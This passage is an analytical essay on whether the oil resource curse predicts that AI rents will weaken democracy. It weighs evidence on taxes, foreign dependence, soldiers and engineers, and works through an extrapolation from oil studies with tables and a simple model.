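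The Intelligence Curse argues that this interest would fade. Companies could trade land, energy, computing and robots among themselves, and an automated economy could serve the goals of rich owners and states. In the extreme case, much of the economy would run without selling anything to ordinary people. This is possible in principle, but only once machines have taken over nearly all production. Until then, AI income differs from oil income because it depends on domestic customers.

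The difference between oil and AI is smaller in countries that export most of their AI products. Taiwan's chip industry, for example, sells mainly to foreign companies, as an oil exporter does. But it employs many skilled people at home, and Taiwan is a democracy.

Countries that buy their AI from abroad are in the opposite position to oil exporters. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that foreign oil companies needed access to something the host country had, whereas AI companies present themselves as suppliers of a resource that any country can "grow". A government that invites them in may gain a data centre and still have little bargaining power.

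A country that hosts AI data centres may have little control over them. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which it will operate with Oracle. Gunitsky notes that they will do so under American law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who relied on those models to run his ministries would have lost much of his administration until then.

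Oil rulers faced foreign pressure too, but after the 1970s they owned the wells and could usually find another buyer. A ruler who seized a foreign-run data centre would have the building and the chips, but he couldn't be sure of getting new models, repairs or replacement parts. This dependence on foreign suppliers makes him less secure than an oil ruler.

Relying on a supplier of AI does not make a ruler depend on his citizens. He has to please the company or foreign government that supplies it, which may care about democracy in his country, or only about access to its energy and military bases. The supplier could press him to treat his people better, as Oman's British backers pressed Sultan Said, or it could help him stay in power.

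### Starting from a rich democracy

Many of the leading AI companies are American, and the country studies found that oil did little or no harm in democracies. Tsui found that large oil discoveries had essentially no effect in democracies, and Wiens and colleagues found that resource dependence did not appreciably reduce how long democracies lasted. If these results carry over, AI rents are much less dangerous for a rich democracy than for an autocracy.

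The oil findings carry over to AI only in part. Hardly any democracy in the studies got most of its income from resources, so the results describe what happened when elected governments received a moderate extra income. Ross's estimates for rich democracies were also too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

Today's democracies may not be in good health when AI rents arrive. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites V-Dem data that put the level of democracy experienced by the average person in 2024 back at its 1985 level. Autocracies now outnumber democracies by 91 to 88, for the first time in twenty years. Almost 40% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic. Oil did the most harm where rulers already faced few limits, so a democracy that loses its courts and independent press before AI rents arrive might get less protection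 from its democratic past.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the more basic objection that nobody has proved the standard account of the resource curse. The commenter is right that comparing Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo cannot show that good institutions saved Norway from the curse, because the two countries differ in so many ways. Drago and Laine replied by citing three scholars who explain the curse through the incentives that a state's revenue creates.

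Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions, so that countries that depend on the same export come to resemble each other. Frederick Cooper described oil states in Africa as "spigot" economies, where a few foreign companies extract the oil with little local labour and whoever controls the tap collects the rent. Miguel Centeno found a similar pattern in nineteenth-century Latin America. Peru's income from guano, the bird droppings it sold as fertiliser, let the government abolish other taxes and put off modernising its finances. By 1900 nitrate and iodine provided half of Chile's revenue.

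These histories give the theory more support than a comparison of Norway with Congo, and they show that oil is not the only source of such income. But they explain cases more than they test the theory against other explanations, and the nearly 5,000 citations that Drago and Laine mention for Karl's work measure its influence rather than its accuracy. Karl also made an exception for countries that had built a strong state before the export began. The United States and the other rich democracies built strong states long before AI. If Karl is right, there is more reason to worry about countries with weak states than about these democracies.

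Voters in a democracy can also act while they still have economic power. *How to Count AIs* argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and that governments could concentrate redistribution on those who lose their jobs. Unlike oil-rich autocrats, US politicians have to compete for office, and some have started to propose such policies. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar want to tax AI instead of labour and spend the money on health insurance and retraining for displaced workers. At present, American employers pay payroll tax on a worker but none on software that does the same job.

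An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) expresses doubt that the vote would keep its value. Citizens have something to withhold when the economy depends on them. If they lived on a stipend, they might have more goods but less standing, because neither the government nor the owners of industry would need anything from them. The article acknowledges that data centres differ from oil wells.

A vote's power does not depend on the voter's usefulness as long as officials count it and soldiers obey the winner. Pensioners have considerable influence over elected governments although most no longer work. But an election binds a ruler only because other people will enforce the result, so whether the vote could protect citizens after full automation depends on who or what would enforce it then.

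### Workers, officials and soldiers

Oil reduced rulers' need for their citizens' money, but they still needed people to run the state. Kulveit and colleagues name taxes, the security services and the legal system as areas where states now depend on citizens and might come to depend on AI. The oil studies cover taxes but provide almost no evidence on the security services or the legal system.

The nearest parallel to AI is the use of foreign guards. Gunitsky writes that Bahrain staffs its police mostly with Pakistanis and bars its Shia citizens from the armed forces. In 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could suppress internal revolts. Foreigners have no relatives in a rival faction and no local supporters. Oil money thus let these rulers rely somewhat less on citizens as soldiers, which is close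 to what the labour claim predicts for AI.

But foreign soldiers are still people who can refuse to fire, demand more pay or go home. Machines might do none of these things, in which case an automated force would leave a ruler less dependent on other people's cooperation than mercenaries ever have. However, a fault or a hostile engineer could disable every machine at once, which rarely happens to an army of people.

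Gunitsky argues that engineers could also act more quietly, for example by delaying a warning during a coup, because they decide what information the ruler sees. He cites Russia as evidence that governments already know how much they need such people. When computer specialists began to leave the country after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the Kremlin gave technology workers deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. A regime cannot tell in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep many of them content.

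The group with bargaining power is larger than the few people who maintain a particular AI system, though its members may be happy to accept privileges for themselves. Engineers also have leverage only as long as AI systems depend on them. Gunitsky spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced the systems would soon be fully autonomous.

Automation could also make it cheaper for a state to control its citizens. Mandiner describes a hypothetical state in which the same system manages people's benefits, health care and digital identity and measures their political obedience. It cites a 2023 study by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues, who examined more than 40,000 computer-vision papers and patents and found that this research increasingly fed into surveillance. The study does not show that surveillance lets a ruler govern without public consent.

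Another commenter on LessWrong thought that Drago and Laine overemphasized economic effects, which the commenter considered weak or slow. The commenter argued that if people lose control of their societies, the cause is more likely to be an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying than a lack of economic power. Drago and Laine reply that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks. They acknowledge that their mechanism works through selection pressure, meaning that states and companies that keep spending on people lose out to those that don't. They concede that such pressure is often slow, but they expect AI to speed it up.

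The oil evidence gives the objection some support. Tsui measured the effect of oil discoveries after three decades, and Andersen and Ross allowed five years for each change in oil income to affect democracy, whereas a coup takes days. If AI progresses as fast as Drago and Laine expect, a group that controls the best systems could overthrow a government long before that government's revenue resembles an oil state's.

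### What a direct extrapolation would give

It is tempting to take an estimate from the oil studies and apply it to AI. Suppose a country receives $10,000 of AI rent per head each year. Andersen and Ross estimated the effect of a $2,618 rise in oil income per head. The AI income is 3.8 times as large, so the predicted change in the country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

change = (10,000 / 2,618) × estimated effect of a $2,618 rise.

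If oil's effect began after 1980, the estimated fall is 1.0 point, which extrapolates to about 4 points over five years, a change that might be hard to notice. If it began after 1984, the estimated fall is 4.7 points, which extrapolates to 18 points and would be a serious loss of democracy.

| Assumption | Effect begins after 1980 | Effect begins after 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rent acts exactly like oil income | −4 | −18 |
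| The same, with the margin of error | −10 to +2 | −27 to −8 |
| Only the money that reaches the government matters | −1 | −4 |
| The country is a democracy, and oil harms only autocracies | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the case where an oil government keeps 90 cents of every dollar of oil sold and the AI country taxes rents at 21%, the US federal rate on company profits. The AI country's government then receives $2,100 per head, as much as an oil government would get from about $2,300 of oil per head. This assumption about tax reduces the predicted harm by more than three-quarters.

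The last row follows because Andersen and Ross's estimate pools autocracies with democracies. If autocracies had four-fifths of the oil income in the data and oil harmed only them, a pooled estimate of −4.7 would combine an effect of about −5.9 in autocracies with no effect in democracies, and so would be inaccurate for both.

The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar does as much harm as the one before. On the 1984 estimate, $60,000 per head would take away 108 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Andersen and Ross suspect there is a threshold beyond which autocrats have enough money to resist pressure for democracy. Past that point, more money would change little. Norway's rule allows its government to spend about $9,000 per person from the oil fund each year, and the country has remained a democracy.

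For the United States, the example's $10,000 per head would be about $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly thirteen times Nvidia's profits at their latest pace. An economy that produced so much AI rent would probably have changed in other ways, most importantly in how much work it still needed from people. Every country in Andersen and Ross's data needed workers, officials and soldiers. Their estimate is therefore of the effect of more oil money while that need stays the same, and adjusting the arithmetic can't show what happens when the need disappears.

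### The argument step by step

The table lists the evidence from oil on each step of the argument about AI. A step can be well supported by that evidence and still not apply to AI.

| Step in the AI argument | Oil evidence that bears on it | Strength of that evidence | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI yields large rents. | None. Oil rents come from cheap fields and limits on supply. | None | No. It depends on competition among AI companies and their suppliers. |
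| The state or a small group captures the rents. | Governments took nearly all oil profits in the 1970s. Russia broke up its largest private oil company. | Strong, as history | In part. Few governments have leading AI companies to seize, and computing can move. |
| The rents replace revenue from citizens. | Cassidy found lower taxes in countries whose geology favoured oil. Brazilian towns did not cut theirs. | Moderate | Only if the rents reach the treasury. Labour taxes could fall with nothing to replace them. |
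| Rulers then respond less to citizens. | Most studies since 1980 find that oil helps autocracies last, though some price studies disagree. Results for democracies are mostly near zero or imprecise. | Moderate for autocracies, weak for democracies | Probably to autocracies that collect the rents. It gives no reliable forecast for rich democracies. |
| AI also replaces citizens' labour in the economy, the civil service and the army. | Gulf monarchies use migrant workers and foreign guards. | Very weak | No. Those rulers still depend on people. |
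| Existing institutions do not prevent the result. | Norway, the discovery studies and the Brazilian towns suggest that institutions limit the harm. | Moderate, and against this step | In part. People ran those institutions and could refuse orders. |

The table treats the labour claim as almost untested, and this has consequences for both sides of the dispute. Let R be the rent per head that reaches the government, and A the share of the country's work, including the work of ruling it, that machines do in place of citizens. A simple model of the change in democracy is

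change = aR + bA + cRA.

The number a measures the effect of rents alone, b the effect of replacing people, and c any extra effect when both happen together. In every oil study A, the extent to which people are replaced, is close to zero, so the second and third terms vanish. Researchers can therefore estimate only a, however many countries and years they add.

Oil data could help to show whether the critics of the resource curse or the believers are right about a, but they cannot reveal b or c. Suppose the critics are right and a is zero. If b is −30, automating half of the country's work would still lower its democracy score by 15 points, and no oil study would have predicted the drop. If the believers are right, a is strongly negative, but automation would add nothing to the harm from rents if b and c were both zero.

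Better oil data would therefore not settle the labour claim. The evidence has to come from places where a ruler's need for people changed, such as countries that adopted or abandoned conscription, or regimes that replaced local police with foreigners or machines. Even in these cases, A has so far moved only slightly from zero.
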